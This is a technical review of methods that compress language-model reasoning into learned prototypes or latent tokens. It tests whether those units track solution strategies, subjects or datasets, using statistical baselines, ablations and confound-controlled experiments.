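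| Possible meaning of "activation" | Varies between problems? | Used in writing the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in A, as published | No | Yes |
| Weights in A, if the queries also receive the question | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity of each prototype to the question's hidden states | Yes | No |
| Similarity of each prototype to the thinking tokens after layer 32 | Yes | No |
| Router's weights, transferred to the prototypes | Yes | No, only in choosing the fast or slow model |

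Only the second row would support the claim that the model selects prototypes to suit the problem. The last three rows are readouts, which could differ clearly between algebra and calculus because the question's hidden states differ, even if the codebook had the same effect on both.

### How much concentration to expect from noise

Zheng and colleagues describe the activations as sparse, partly because the ten most active prototypes typically hold more than 10/512 of the total weight, or about 2%. This would be true of any 512 weights that are not all equal, because the ten largest would average more than the rest.

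A better baseline is a codebook with random scores. Suppose each prototype's score $s$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a softmax gives it a weight proportional to $e^s$. The top ten prototypes are about 2% of the codebook, so they are roughly those with scores above 2.06. Multiplying the normal density by $e^s$ and rescaling it to integrate to 1 moves its mean from 0 to 1 without changing its variance. The top ten therefore receive about 14% of the weight, which is the probability that a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 2.06.

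So pure noise gives seven times the paper's baseline. The share also depends heavily on the spread of the scores, rising from about 6% at a standard deviation of 0.5 to over 40% at a standard deviation of 2. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would make the activations look sparser without changing which prototypes rank highest.

The second measure of sparsity has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues compute S = 1 − H_n, where H_n is the entropy of the weights (a measure of how evenly they spread) divided by its maximum, ln 512. S is zero only when all the weights are equal. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, it is approximately

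$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\ln 512},$$

or 0.08 when σ = 1. That corresponds to weight spread as evenly as it would be over 310 equal prototypes, which few people would call sparse, although it passes both of the paper's comparisons with uniform weights. To show that training concentrated the weights, the researchers would need to compare the trained codebook with an untrained one whose scores have the same spread.

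### Overlap and the order of the axis

Sparse activations could still be arbitrary, so Zheng and colleagues also look for structure. They report that a problem's ten most active prototypes overlap with those most active for its class, meaning that the two sets share at least one member. Two random sets of ten out of 512 do so with probability

$$1 - \binom{502}{10}\Big/\binom{512}{10} \approx 18\%.$$

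This baseline is too low for a real codebook, because some prototypes are usually more active than others on every problem. If three prototypes are in the top ten for every problem, every problem shares at least three with every class, including the wrong ones. A milder bias also has a large effect. If half the variance in the scores comes from fixed differences between prototypes and the other half is noise, two problems share a top-ten prototype about four times in five, whatever their subjects. Under the published formula, any two problems would share all ten.

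The paper doesn't say how it chose the prototypes for each class. If it averaged the activations of all the class's problems, including the one being tested, it partly compared that problem with itself. In a class of ten problems with random scores, this raises the chance of an overlap from 18% to more than half. The researchers could avoid this by choosing each class's prototypes on one set of problems and testing them on another. To account for chance overlap, they could also report how much the overlap with the right class exceeds the overlap with other classes.

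The remaining evidence of structure is visual. In the plots, algebra and derivative problems have peaks in different regions of the horizontal axis, which lists the 512 prototypes. But prototypes have no natural order, and Zheng and colleagues order them by how strongly their activations correlate across problems. That ordering alone can create such regions.

For example, suppose there are six prototypes and two problems. The first problem activates prototypes 1, 4 and 6, and the second activates 2, 3 and 5. On the original axis, the two problems' peaks are mixed together. But prototypes 1, 4 and 6 rise and fall together, so ordering by correlation gives 1, 4, 6, 2, 3, 5. The first problem now has a peak on the left and the second has one on the right. The same would happen with any two problems whose sets of active prototypes don't overlap, and two random sets of ten have no overlap 82%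 of the time.

More problems don't automatically remove the effect. With 20 problems and 512 prototypes of pure noise, a typical prototype's activations correlate at about 0.6 with those of its closest match. Placing such pairs side by side will produce apparent clusters. The plots would be more convincing if the researchers fixed the order using one set of problems and then plotted activations for new problems in that order. Even then, separate regions for algebra and derivatives would not be evidence of strategies, because those are subjects.

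### What the benchmark scores add

LC-FT might have learned useful strategies even if the plots don't show them. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,832 problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on another 792, as well as on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the table, "LoRA" is a model they fine-tuned on the hints without a codebook, and SoftCoT is an earlier method in which a small assistant model supplies the extra vectors. The counts of solved problems were calculated from the percentages, which for AIME fit a total of 60 problems.

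| Method | AIME | OlympiadBench | Average length of output (AIME / OlympiadBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 50.00% (30) | 20.71% (164) | 6,490 / 2,500 tokens |
| LoRA | 46.67% (28) | 24.12% (191) | 7,730 / 2,791 tokens |
| SoftCoT | 48.33% (29) | 20.96% (166) | 7,241 / 2,654 tokens |
| LC-FT | 55.00% (33) | 25.00% (198) | 7,690 / 2,668 tokens |

On OlympiadBench, LC-FT solved 34 more problems than the untuned model, which is about two standard errors and so probably a real improvement. But LoRA, which has no codebook, solved 27 more than the untuned model, leaving seven that might be due to the codebook. That difference would be significant at the 5% level only if LC-FT and LoRA got different results on at most nine of the 792 problems. Two differently trained models would almost certainly differ on more.

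The choice of settings also favoured LC-FT. Zheng and colleagues tuned the codebook size, the number of thinking tokens and the insertion layer on OlympiadBench. Their best score from this tuning, 25.00%, matches the score in the main results, so they appear to have tuned on the test problems. With 128 prototypes instead of 512, LC-FT scored 22.97%, below LoRA.

On AIME, LC-FT solves three more problems than the untuned model. Even if it solved every problem the untuned model solved plus three more, that result would be as likely by chance as three coin flips all landing the same way, which happens a quarter of the time. LC-FT solves five more problems than LoRA. In the equivalent best case, the result would be as likely by chance as five flips all landing the same way, which happens 6% of the time.

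Repeated runs of a single model can differ by this much. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on small mathematics benchmarks with 20 random seeds each. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds and recommend averaging at least ten runs. Zheng and colleagues avoid random sampling by always choosing the most probable next token, but scores can still vary between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, decoded the same way with 16-bit numbers, as LC-FT does, and varied only the graphics cards and the batch size. Rounding differences changed occasional tokens, and the solutions diverged from there. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 9.15 points for a model that reasons at length and 1.71 points for one whose answers they capped at 2,048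 tokens. LC-FT's answers are between those two models' answers in length.

Memorisation makes small AIME differences even harder to interpret. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods for reasoning models, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.

LC-FT came first among the methods without long reasoning on all four benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues used. On the two programming benchmarks, it solved 64.60% of MBPP, against 63.80% for SoftCoT, and 87.58% of HumanEval, against 85.71%, a lead of about three problems. Four small leads in the same direction are better evidence than one, although the researchers again picked the number of thinking tokens that gave the best HumanEval score.

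A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained much more from LC-FT. Its MBPP score rose from 28.06% to 35.49%, which the researchers describe as a transfer of structured priors. But its average output also fell from 222 tokens to 70, so the model may have learned only to write the function without surrounding text. The researchers report no LoRA result for this model that could distinguish between the two explanations.

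The largest gains in the paper come from adding GainRouter, which raises the AIME score to 73.33% and the OlympiadBench score to 50.51%. These scores nearly match those of the slower reasoning model that GainRouter uses for harder problems. They show that the router saves tokens, but they aren't evidence about strategies in the codebook.

### Removing the codebook

The ablation comes closer to testing whether LC-FT uses its codebook. Zheng and colleagues removed the codebook, the refiner and the LoRA adapters in turn. Removing the codebook reduced accuracy the most in both mathematics and programming, and programming answers became longer or more variable in length. They take this as support for their central claim that the codebook enables fast thinking by replacing long written reasoning with compact strategies.

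The result suggests that the thinking tokens affect the output. But removing the codebook removes all of them at once, so this test can't distinguish a store of strategies from 48 constant vectors that help with every problem. A prompt-tuned model would also do worse without its learned vectors, even if they only reduced its algebra errors.

How the researchers removed the codebook also matters. If they deleted it from a finished model, the adapters would have lost inputs they were trained with, and performance would probably drop whatever the vectors represented. If they trained a new model without the codebook, the result should be similar to the LoRA baseline, which solved only seven fewer OlympiadBench problems. The paper calls the drop on mathematics especially pronounced but doesn't say which procedure the researchers used.

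The researchers could run two further comparisons. They could replace the codebook with 48 freely learned vectors and retrain. If accuracy stayed the same, the prototypes would be unnecessary. The researchers could also solve each problem with the thinking tokens from another problem. Under the published formula, this would change nothing because the tokens are identical for every problem. If the real system does select strategies, tokens from a problem with a different solution method should lower accuracy.

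Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 22.97% with 128 prototypes to 25.00% with 512, and levelled off at 1,024. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 512 prototypes are enough to cover the main strategies, but the rise doesn't require a larger stock of strategies. If the thinking tokens are constant, 128 prototypes are already more than enough to produce any 48 vectors, since each token could put nearly all its weight on its own prototype. A larger codebook might make training easier, or the difference of 16 problems might partly be noise.

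### Two solutions compared

The strongest illustration in the paper is a product of 60 terms, for k from 4 to 63, in which each term is a ratio of logarithms. The rules for powers and for changing the base of a logarithm turn it into

$$\prod_{k=4}^{63} \frac{k^2-1}{k^2-4}\cdot\frac{\log(k+1)}{\log k}.$$

The product telescopes, so most factors cancel with factors in neighbouring terms. The logarithms reduce to log 64 / log 4 = 3. The fractions split into (k − 1)/(k − 2), whose product is 62/2 = 31, and (k + 1)/(k + 2), whose product is 5/65 = 1/13. The full product is 93/13, so the answer, the sum of numerator and denominator, is 106.

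LC-FT took this route and got the right answer, while the untuned model started counting cases of divisibility and got it wrong. This difference in strategy is consistent with the codebook working as claimed. Zheng and colleagues also report that the activation for this problem concentrated on a group of prototypes coherent with "logarithmic simplification + telescoping".

That label covers both a subject (logarithms) and a strategy (telescoping), and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at it. They could separate the two by checking whether the same prototypes are active on a telescoping sum of fractions, which has no logarithms, and inactive on a logarithm problem that doesn't telescope. They also don't report whether LC-FT still finds the telescoping solution without those prototypes. The fine-tuned adapters alone might have been enough to find it, and comparing LC-FT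 with the LoRA model on this problem would have helped rule that out.

The second example, in the appendix, is about a right triangle ABC with a hypotenuse of 38 and two interior points, K and L. Five distances, including the one between K and L, equal 14. LC-FT gave the correct answer, 104, and the untuned model answered 168. Yet both models used the same approach. They put the triangle on a coordinate grid and assumed that its two shorter sides are equal. This assumption is false because it would make the distance between K and L about 13.4 instead of 14.

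The untuned model identified the contradiction, tried another form of symmetry and eventually gave a wrong answer, which it attributed to "checking online". LC-FT continued from the false assumption. The paper omits the steps between that point and the answer of 104, so a reader can't tell whether LC-FT corrected the mistake or reached the answer some other way.

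## Does a prototype follow the strategy, the subject or the dataset?

Strategy tends to vary with subject, and most datasets contain one kind of problem, so a prototype that follows only the strategy, the subject or the dataset can seem to follow all three. A researcher can tell which one it follows with a few hundred labelled problems and standard statistics.

### A test on labelled problems

Suppose a researcher has a codebook of 512 prototypes and a collection of solved problems. Before looking at any activations, she labels each problem with its strategy, its subject and the dataset it came from. She runs the model and records which prototypes are active on each problem. If the model uses hard selection, she can count a prototype as active when it is selected at any token. For blended prototypes or SAE features, she needs a rule fixed in advance, such as counting the ten with the largest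 weights.

She can begin with the codebook as a whole. If $S_i$ is the set of prototypes active on problem i, the overlap of two problems is

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|},$$

the share of prototypes active on either problem that are active on both. If the codebook reflects strategies, problems with the same strategy should overlap more than problems with different strategies. Zheng and colleagues reported only the overlap between a problem and its own class, which is half of this comparison. The researcher also has to deal with subject, because two induction proofs about prime numbers may overlap on account of the primes. The most useful comparison is between pairs that share a strategy but not a subject and pairs that share neither.

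To test a single prototype, let X be 1 when it is active on a problem and 0 when it isn't, and let Y be the problem's strategy. The mutual information between them is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

This measures, in bits, how much the prototype's activity reduces uncertainty about the strategy. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the prototype perfectly separates two equally common strategies. To hold the task T fixed, she computes the same quantity within each task and averages the results:

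$$I(X;Y \mid T) = \sum_t p(t) \sum_{x,y} p(x,y \mid t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid t)}{p(x \mid t)\,p(y \mid t)}.$$

Subject or dataset can take the place of T. High conditional information still doesn't guarantee that a prototype follows strategy. For example, a prototype that is active on every induction proof in number theory and every direct proof in combinatorics can carry a full bit of conditional information, but its activation indicates a different strategy in each subject. The researcher should check that the activation rates differ in the same direction in every task.

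Mutual information estimated from a sample is almost always above zero, even for a prototype that follows nothing. To find out how large it gets by chance, she shuffles the strategy labels among the problems, recomputes it, and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

For the conditional version, the researcher shuffles labels only among problems in the same task, which preserves all differences between tasks. In both versions, she has to shuffle whole problems rather than tokens or steps, because the steps of one solution resemble each other and aren't independent evidence.

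With 512 prototypes and a 5% threshold, about 26 would pass by chance even if none followed a strategy. One remedy is to record the largest value among all 512 prototypes in each shuffle. A prototype then passes only if its value in the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method also accounts for prototypes that tend to be active together.

A prototype that passes could still depend on the particular problems or training run. The researcher should select and name it using some tasks, test it on others, and retrain the codebook from new random seeds. Prototype numbers are arbitrary, so prototype 40 in one run need not correspond to prototype 40 in the next. She can match prototypes across runs by their activations on one set of problems, then repeat the test on another set.

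### A prototype that seems to detect induction

A constructed example shows why the conditional version matters. A proof by induction establishes a first case and then shows that each case implies the next, while a direct proof derives the result directly from the assumptions. Suppose a prototype is active on 80% of induction proofs and 78% of direct proofs in number theory, but on only 6% and 5% in combinatorics. The prototype clearly follows the subject, because its rate differs greatly between subjects and barely differs between proof types within each subject.

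Now suppose that 90 of the researcher's 100 induction proofs come from number theory, but only 10 of her 100 direct proofs do. The prototype is active on 90 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.06 = 72.6 induction proofs and on 10 × 0.78 + 90 × 0.05 = 12.3 direct proofs, so it looks like a good induction detector.

| Proofs compared | Active on induction | Active on direct proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 73% | 12% | 60 points |
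| Number theory only | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Combinatorics only | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Crossed collection, 100 proofs of each kind in each subject | 43% | 41.5% | 1.5 points |

In the original collection, the prototype carries 0.29 bits of information about strategy and 0.48 bits about subject. Holding subject fixed reduces the information about strategy to about 0.00015 bits, while holding strategy fixed still leaves 0.18 bits about subject.

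The two ways of shuffling lead to opposite conclusions. If the researcher shuffles strategy labels among all 200 proofs, the gap is usually within about 7 points of zero, so the real gap of 60 points looks much too large to be chance. If she shuffles only within each subject, most of the induction labels stay in number theory, so the shuffled gaps also centre on 60 points and the real gap is unremarkable. She needs the shuffles to interpret the conditional information too, because with 200 proofs, chance alone would produce an estimate of roughly 0.007 bits, nearly 50 times the true value.

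Conditioning on subject can't fully correct for an unbalanced collection, though. This one has only ten direct proofs in number theory and ten induction proofs in combinatorics, so the test would often miss a modest effect of strategy. If every induction proof came from number theory and every direct proof from combinatorics, shuffling within subjects would change nothing, and it would be impossible to separate the effect of strategy from that of subject.

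The better solution is to collect equal numbers of proofs for all four combinations of strategy and subject. With 100 proofs of each combination, the prototype is active on 43% of induction proofs and 41.5% of direct proofs, but on 79% of number theory proofs and 5.5% of combinatorics proofs. Its activation rate therefore differs mainly by subject. A prototype that followed induction would be active much more often on induction proofs than on direct proofs in both subjects.

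She can control for subject even more tightly by using two proofs of the same theorem, such as that the first n odd numbers add up to n². An induction proof adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² and gets (n + 1)². A direct proof pairs terms from opposite ends, so that each pair adds up to 2n and the terms average n. She could cross dataset and wording in the same way, but she would need more problems.

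### Prototypes made from written steps

Codebooks built from written reasoning are good candidates for this test, because each prototype comes with sentences a person can read. *CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns each step of a written solution into one of a small set of new tokens, called functional tokens. Each is meant to represent a reusable operation. The language model then writes a short sequence of these tokens instead of the full solution.

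The written solutions come from two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which solve the training problems step by step. A program splits each solution at its numbered steps. A sentence embedding model then converts step j of problem i into a vector $z_{ij}$, so that steps with similar meanings have similar vectors.

These vectors partly reflect the situation in the problem, so two steps about shopping may end up close together even if one adds and the other subtracts. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues subtract the average over the problem's $m_i$ steps:

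$$z'_{ij} = z_{ij} - \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i} z_{ik}.$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for the situation and one for the operation. A shopping problem has an addition step at (5, 1) and a subtraction step at (5, −1). A farming problem has the same operations at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). After centring, both problems have steps at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the two addition steps match.

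Next, an encoder maps the centred vectors to vectors $x_n$, and a balancing procedure distributes them among K provisional prototypes $\tilde e_k$. It starts from the affinities

$$A_{nk} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_n - \tilde e_k\rVert^2}{\lambda}\right),$$

where λ controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. The procedure rescales the rows and columns of A in turn until each step has a total weight of 1 and each prototype has an equal share of all the steps. Each step then goes to the prototype where its weight is largest. For example, suppose four steps are all closer to prototype P than to prototype Q, with affinities in the ratios 9:1, 4:1, 3:2 and 11:9. After balancing, their weights on P are about 0.76, 0.59, 0.35 and 0.30, so the last two steps go to Q.

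The codebook starts from this balanced assignment. Training then adjusts the prototypes so that a decoder can rebuild the centred vectors from them, much as in VQLC. Finally, Lee and colleagues add one new token per prototype to the language model's vocabulary and fine-tune the model to write the token sequences. After each functional token, the model may also write a brief result in ordinary text, such as the number a calculation produced. It writes the answer last.

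The method works reasonably well as compression. With Qwen3-8B, the version that keeps all the results solved 71% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 91% for full written reasoning. It took less than a fifth of the time. Accuracy on GSM8K was 42% without centring, and 35% with random vectors in place of the step embeddings. So the assignment of steps to tokens affects accuracy.

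### Operations or dataset formats?

Lee and colleagues interpreted some of the frequent tokens by looking at steps assigned to each and naming the operation. They published five tokens with three example steps each.

| Token | Frequency | Label | Content of the example steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3,528 | Choose answer | Picking option (C) or (E) |
| 18 | 3,335 | Commonsense | Facts about attics, beaches and army captains |
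| 23 | 3,051 | Multiplication or division | Cost of bananas, number of statues, pairs tried on |
| 16 | 2,745 | Addition | Prices, savings, peaches in a basket |
| 3 | 2,635 | Subtraction | Money still needed, an insurance payment, 28 − 15 |

The three arithmetic tokens do seem to correspond to operations. The addition examples cover clothes, savings and fruit, so the token isn't tied to one situation. It is harder to tell whether it follows the operation or the symbol, because all three addition examples contain a plus sign. The examples for the multiplication-or-division token all contain an asterisk, and none shows a division. A researcher could rewrite "16 * 2 = 32" as "16 + 16 = 32" or "twice sixteen is thirty-two" and see which token each version receives.

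The two most frequent tokens in the table, "choose answer" and "commonsense", are less convincing. Lee and colleagues trained on five datasets: three of arithmetic word problems, one about tracking whether a coin is heads or tails, and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The "choose answer" token might represent a general operation of weighing alternatives, but only CommonsenseQA offers lettered options, so the token might just mark the last step of a CommonsenseQA solution. "Commonsense" hardly names an operation, and CommonsenseQA solutions use everyday facts far more than solutions in the other datasets do.

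The balancing step adds to this concern. CommonsenseQA supplied a quarter of the training problems, but its sequences average 8.2 functional tokens, compared with 3 to 4 for the other datasets. If those averages hold for the training problems, CommonsenseQA supplied about 46% of the steps. Balanced assignment would therefore initially give it nearly half the codebook, however few distinct operations its solutions contain. The coin problems made up more than half of the training problems, but none of the published examples involves a coin.

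Lee and colleagues checked whether tokens depend on the individual question, using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance-level match and 1 for a perfect one. With 128 tokens, the score was 0.113 without centring and 0.000 with it. They conclude that centring suppresses the question's situation and preserves reusable reasoning.

This check can't rule out that the tokens depend on the dataset. Suppose each problem had five steps, and half of the 128 tokens appeared only in one dataset and half only in another. Every token would then identify its dataset, but the adjusted score for question identity would still be below 0.01. The score mainly reflects how often steps of the same problem share a token, which is rare with five steps whether 128 tokens are available or 64. Centring also lowers the score without making any token more general, because the centred vectors of a problem's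 steps must add up to zero, which pushes them apart.

The analysis lacks a count of each token in each dataset and the mutual information between token and dataset. If token 25 occurred only in CommonsenseQA, the researchers could separate operation from format by adding five answer options to arithmetic problems and removing the options from commonsense questions. A token for multiple-choice format should then appear in the arithmetic problems and disappear from the commonsense questions. They could first look for the token in ScienceQA, another multiple-choice dataset on which they evaluated the model.

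A second gap is that the labels describe steps Gemma and Llama wrote, while the fine-tuned model writes no step to inspect when it produces token 23. It does write results between tokens, which allow an easy test. If token 23 means multiplication or division, the number after it should usually be a product or quotient of earlier numbers.

Even if the arithmetic labels are accurate, an operation doesn't identify a strategy. Keeping a running total and pairing the numbers both use addition to sum the numbers from 1 to 100. Centring may also remove the strategy, since it subtracts whatever all the steps of a solution have in common. If every step adds one more term to a running total, the repeated addition is part of the average and is subtracted along with the subject. The order of the tokens might still reveal the strategy, since a running total would produce a long run of additions and pairing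 would end with a multiplication. Lee and colleagues found that token sequences tended to be longer for harder problems, but they did not analyse the order of the tokens.

### Tokens that belong to one task

In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) trained models to write a planning token before each reasoning step, then the step itself in ordinary words. They compared several ways of choosing the token. One used the arithmetic operation in the step, so a person could read the plan directly. Two others grouped the steps automatically, with K-Means or with SQ-VAE, a network that learns to rebuild each step's vector from a blend of prototypes. A control used the same generic token before every step.

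| Token before each step | GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | GSM8K, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 44.6% |
| Generic | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| Arithmetic operation | 39.5% | 41.9% |
| K-Means group | 39.1% | 49.6% |
| SQ-VAE group | 40.0% | 50.6% |

With the larger model, the readable tokens did worse than no tokens, while the learned groups did best. A token can evidently help a model without matching an operation a person would name. However, the generic token, which can't encode a plan, produced a gain over the plain 13B model more than half as large as SQ-VAE's. The remaining lead of 2.7 points is about 1.4 standard errors on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, although the learned groups also beat the generic token on the other three datasets.

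The groups could easily reflect subject. Wang and colleagues computed each step's vector from a language model's hidden states after it had read the whole problem and solution, so the vector also contains information about the question and the earlier steps. They didn't centre the vectors. They describe the tokens as "specialized within one task" and see this as a difference from earlier methods. It also limits what the tokens can show about reusable strategies, because there is no way to check whether a token keeps its meaning in another task.

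*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of the written reasoning with prototypes. Its encoder compresses each stretch of 16 text tokens into one prototype. During training, prototypes replace a randomly chosen length of text at the start of the solution, and the rest stays in words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1% on GSM8K when trained this way, compared with 80.1% when trained on full written solutions. Across three model sizes and seven mathematics benchmarks, responses were 17% shorter on average.

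These prototypes are unlikely to correspond to strategies. A span of sixteen tokens can end in the middle of a calculation or cover the end of one step and the beginning of the next. As in Chang and colleagues' method, a decoder has to reproduce the exact text, so the prototypes also have to encode wording. Su and colleagues trained a separate codebook for each benchmark, with 64 prototypes for logic puzzles, 512 for mazes and 1,024 for mathematics. A prototype for "try another route" in the maze codebook would have no counterpart in the others unless somebody matched prototypes across codebooks.

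Their analysis of why the method works doesn't examine what the prototypes mean. For two questions, they compared attention, the weight a model puts on each earlier token. The model with prototypes put more weight on numbers and on words such as "earns" and "costs" than a model trained on written solutions did. That suggests it focuses on relevant parts of the question, but two questions are a very small sample, and the result would be the same whatever each prototype represented. They point out that the decoder can translate prototypes back into readable text. But the decoder also receives a summary of the question, so some of the content in a translation may come from that summary.

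### Tokens that start without a meaning

The tokens in CIRF and *Token Assorted* begin as summaries of text. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) instead adds 64 tokens to the model's vocabulary that start as random vectors and acquire a use through training. The model writes up to 128 of these abstract tokens between the question and its response.

In the first phase of training, the model sees a question, a written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can draw on the written solution directly, but the answer can draw on it only through the hidden states at those tokens. The model then trains on generating abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning rewards sequences that lead to good responses. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B reached 90.8% with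 an average of 144 tokens, compared with 92.6% and 1,671 tokens when it reasoned in words.

Ramji and colleagues present two findings as signs of a learned reasoning language. One is that after reinforcement learning, the model uses a few tokens often and many rarely, roughly following the power law seen in natural-language words. They suggest that the model uses the frequent tokens for concepts that come up often. But a power law is weak evidence of meaning. Random typing on a keyboard with a space bar also produces "words" with roughly this distribution, and reinforcement learning tends to amplify small initial preferences. When the researchers skipped the first training phase, token use still became very uneven, yet the model performed slightly worse on MATH-500 than it had before any training.

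The other finding is stronger. Shuffling the abstract tokens within each sequence lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the original model's 82.4%. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. Token order therefore affects accuracy, and reinforcement learning increased that effect. This is consistent with a language in which tokens combine into plans, but also with a model that has learned to produce useful hidden states from familiar sequences and is disrupted by unfamiliar ones.

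Neither finding connects a token to a strategy, a subject or anything else a person could name, and Ramji and colleagues leave the concepts behind the tokens to future analysis. A first attempt would need little new data, because the problems in MATH-500 already have subject labels. A researcher could use them to compute how much each of the 64 tokens reveals about subject. She would then have to label the solutions by strategy and compute how much each token reveals about strategy among problems on the same subject. She should also count how often each token appears, not just whether it appears, since a dominant token may be present in nearly every sequence.

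### When features identify the dataset perfectly

SAE features raise the same problem. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained SAEs on hidden states from GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 355 million parameters. They used 300 prompts from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (science questions), StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) and LogiQA (logical deduction). Each SAE had 256 features, 13 of which were active on any given prompt.

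A small classifier identified the type of reasoning from the features with 100% accuracy, and Meherab and colleagues call the features strongly "domain-informative". But each type of reasoning corresponds to one dataset, so the classifier may have recognised the dataset. They acknowledge that it may have relied on the format of the prompts. Prompts averaged 22.6 words for ARC-Challenge, 9.6 for StrategyQA and close to zero for LogiQA, which stores most of its text in a separate field. They also report training a separate SAE for each dataset. If the classifier combined features from those SAEs, it could have succeeded only because each SAE has its own set of frequently active features.

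The researchers then fitted a graph for each dataset to show which features predict which others. LogiQA's graph looked most like a chain, which they consider consistent with step-by-step deduction. Since they fitted each graph to a different dataset, prompt length and format could also explain the differences in shape. To support the graphs, they measured how much deleting a well-connected feature changes the features it points to, relative to deleting a random one. The average ratio was 5.65, where 1 is chance. However, they calculated these changes from the fitted graph's equations without running GPT-2 again. Random features often point to nothing, so deleting them has no effect and the ratio rises to its cap of 10.

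A crossed experiment would put science questions and logic problems into prompts of the same length and layout, and train one SAE on all of them. For the existing data, a classifier given only the word count would show how much of the perfect score could come from length alone.

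## Can a latent variable be trained to carry one strategy across problems?

Nobody knows for certain which strategies a model uses on competition mathematics or school word problems, so researchers who study codebooks have had no known strategies to check their prototypes against. Altabaa and Lafferty taught language models to solve simple problems by several known procedures, then trained a vector z, called a latent variable, to control which procedure a model follows. They withheld the names of the procedures while training z and used them only to check the result.

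In the main experiments, the latent variable is a vector of 64 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It is continuous rather than a codebook of discrete entries, so the experiments test a related method and give only indirect evidence about discrete prototypes.

### Splitting a model into a router and a generator

The method starts from a finished base model, which gives each possible solution y of a problem x a probability p(y|x). If the model knows several strategies, this distribution mixes them, and no single variable identifies the one in use. Altabaa and Lafferty look for two components that together reproduce the mixture:

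$$p(y \mid x) \approx \int r(z \mid x)\, g(y \mid x, z)\, dz .$$

The router r maps the problem to a distribution over z by passing the final-layer hidden state through two learned matrices, which give a mean and a variance for each number in z. The model samples z from this distribution before it writes any of the solution. A learned projection turns the sampled z into one extra input vector, placed among the vectors for the ordinary tokens. The generator g then writes the solution, and every token of the solution can attend to this extra vector.

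Training needs a third component, the posterior q(z|x,y), because the training solutions don't come with a value of z. The posterior reads a problem and its solution and infers which values of z would suit them. After training, only the router supplies z. The router and generator share one set of weights, and the posterior has its own. Both sets start as copies of the base model, and the researchers adjust them with LoRA adapters.

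Many choices of r and g satisfy the equation, including some in which z records only formatting or nothing at all. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore also require that changing z changes the strategy on a given problem, and that the same z produces the same strategy on related problems.

### Why standard training can leave the latent unused

The standard objective for models of this kind is the negative evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

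$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log g(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\Vert\, r(z \mid x)\big).$$

The first term, reconstruction, is high when the generator assigns the solution low probability given z. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior over z is from the router's distribution, which is computed without access to the solution. This term penalizes any information about the solution that z carries.

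A model adding 3, 7, 2 and 8 from left to right writes 3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20. A model adding them in pairs writes 3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20. Suppose the base model uses each strategy half the time and its output is otherwise deterministic. The two solutions are identical up to the first semicolon, and then one continues with a 1 and the other with a 2. The model gives each of these symbols a probability of one half, so the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability) is ln 2, or about 0.693. Every other symbol is certain, so its surprisal is zero.

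If the generator ignores z, the reconstruction loss is 0.693 and the divergence is zero. If z instead determines the strategy, with half of the router's probability in a region for left-to-right solutions and half in a region for pairwise ones, the generator can predict every symbol and the reconstruction loss is zero. But the posterior then has to put all its probability in a region where the router put only half, so the divergence is ln 2 and the total is still 0.693. The total is the same in intermediate cases. If the posterior picks the right region 90% of the time, the reconstruction loss is 0.325 and the divergence is 0.368.

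The objective therefore gives the same score whether or not the model uses its latent. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) derives this result for sufficiently flexible models and demonstrates it on data generated from two hidden classes. A good latent should have carried about 0.5 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Under the standard objective, the model matched the data almost perfectly, but its latent carried only 0.0002 nats. When the researchers instead trained the same model to reach a target of 0.5 nats, the latent carried 0.4999 nats and separated the two classes. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results.

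In practice, when using z and ignoring it give equal loss, the generator tends to ignore it. The generator starts as a copy of a model that already predicts the solutions well without z. Using a latent also adds to the loss whenever the posterior is imprecise, as Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) point out in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*. With a Gaussian latent, this increase is unavoidable in the sum example, because the router can only propose a single bell curve and the two strategies need two separate clusters. If z is one number and the cluster centres are four standard deviations apart, the total loss is about 0.865 even with the best router, compared with 0.693 for ignoring z.

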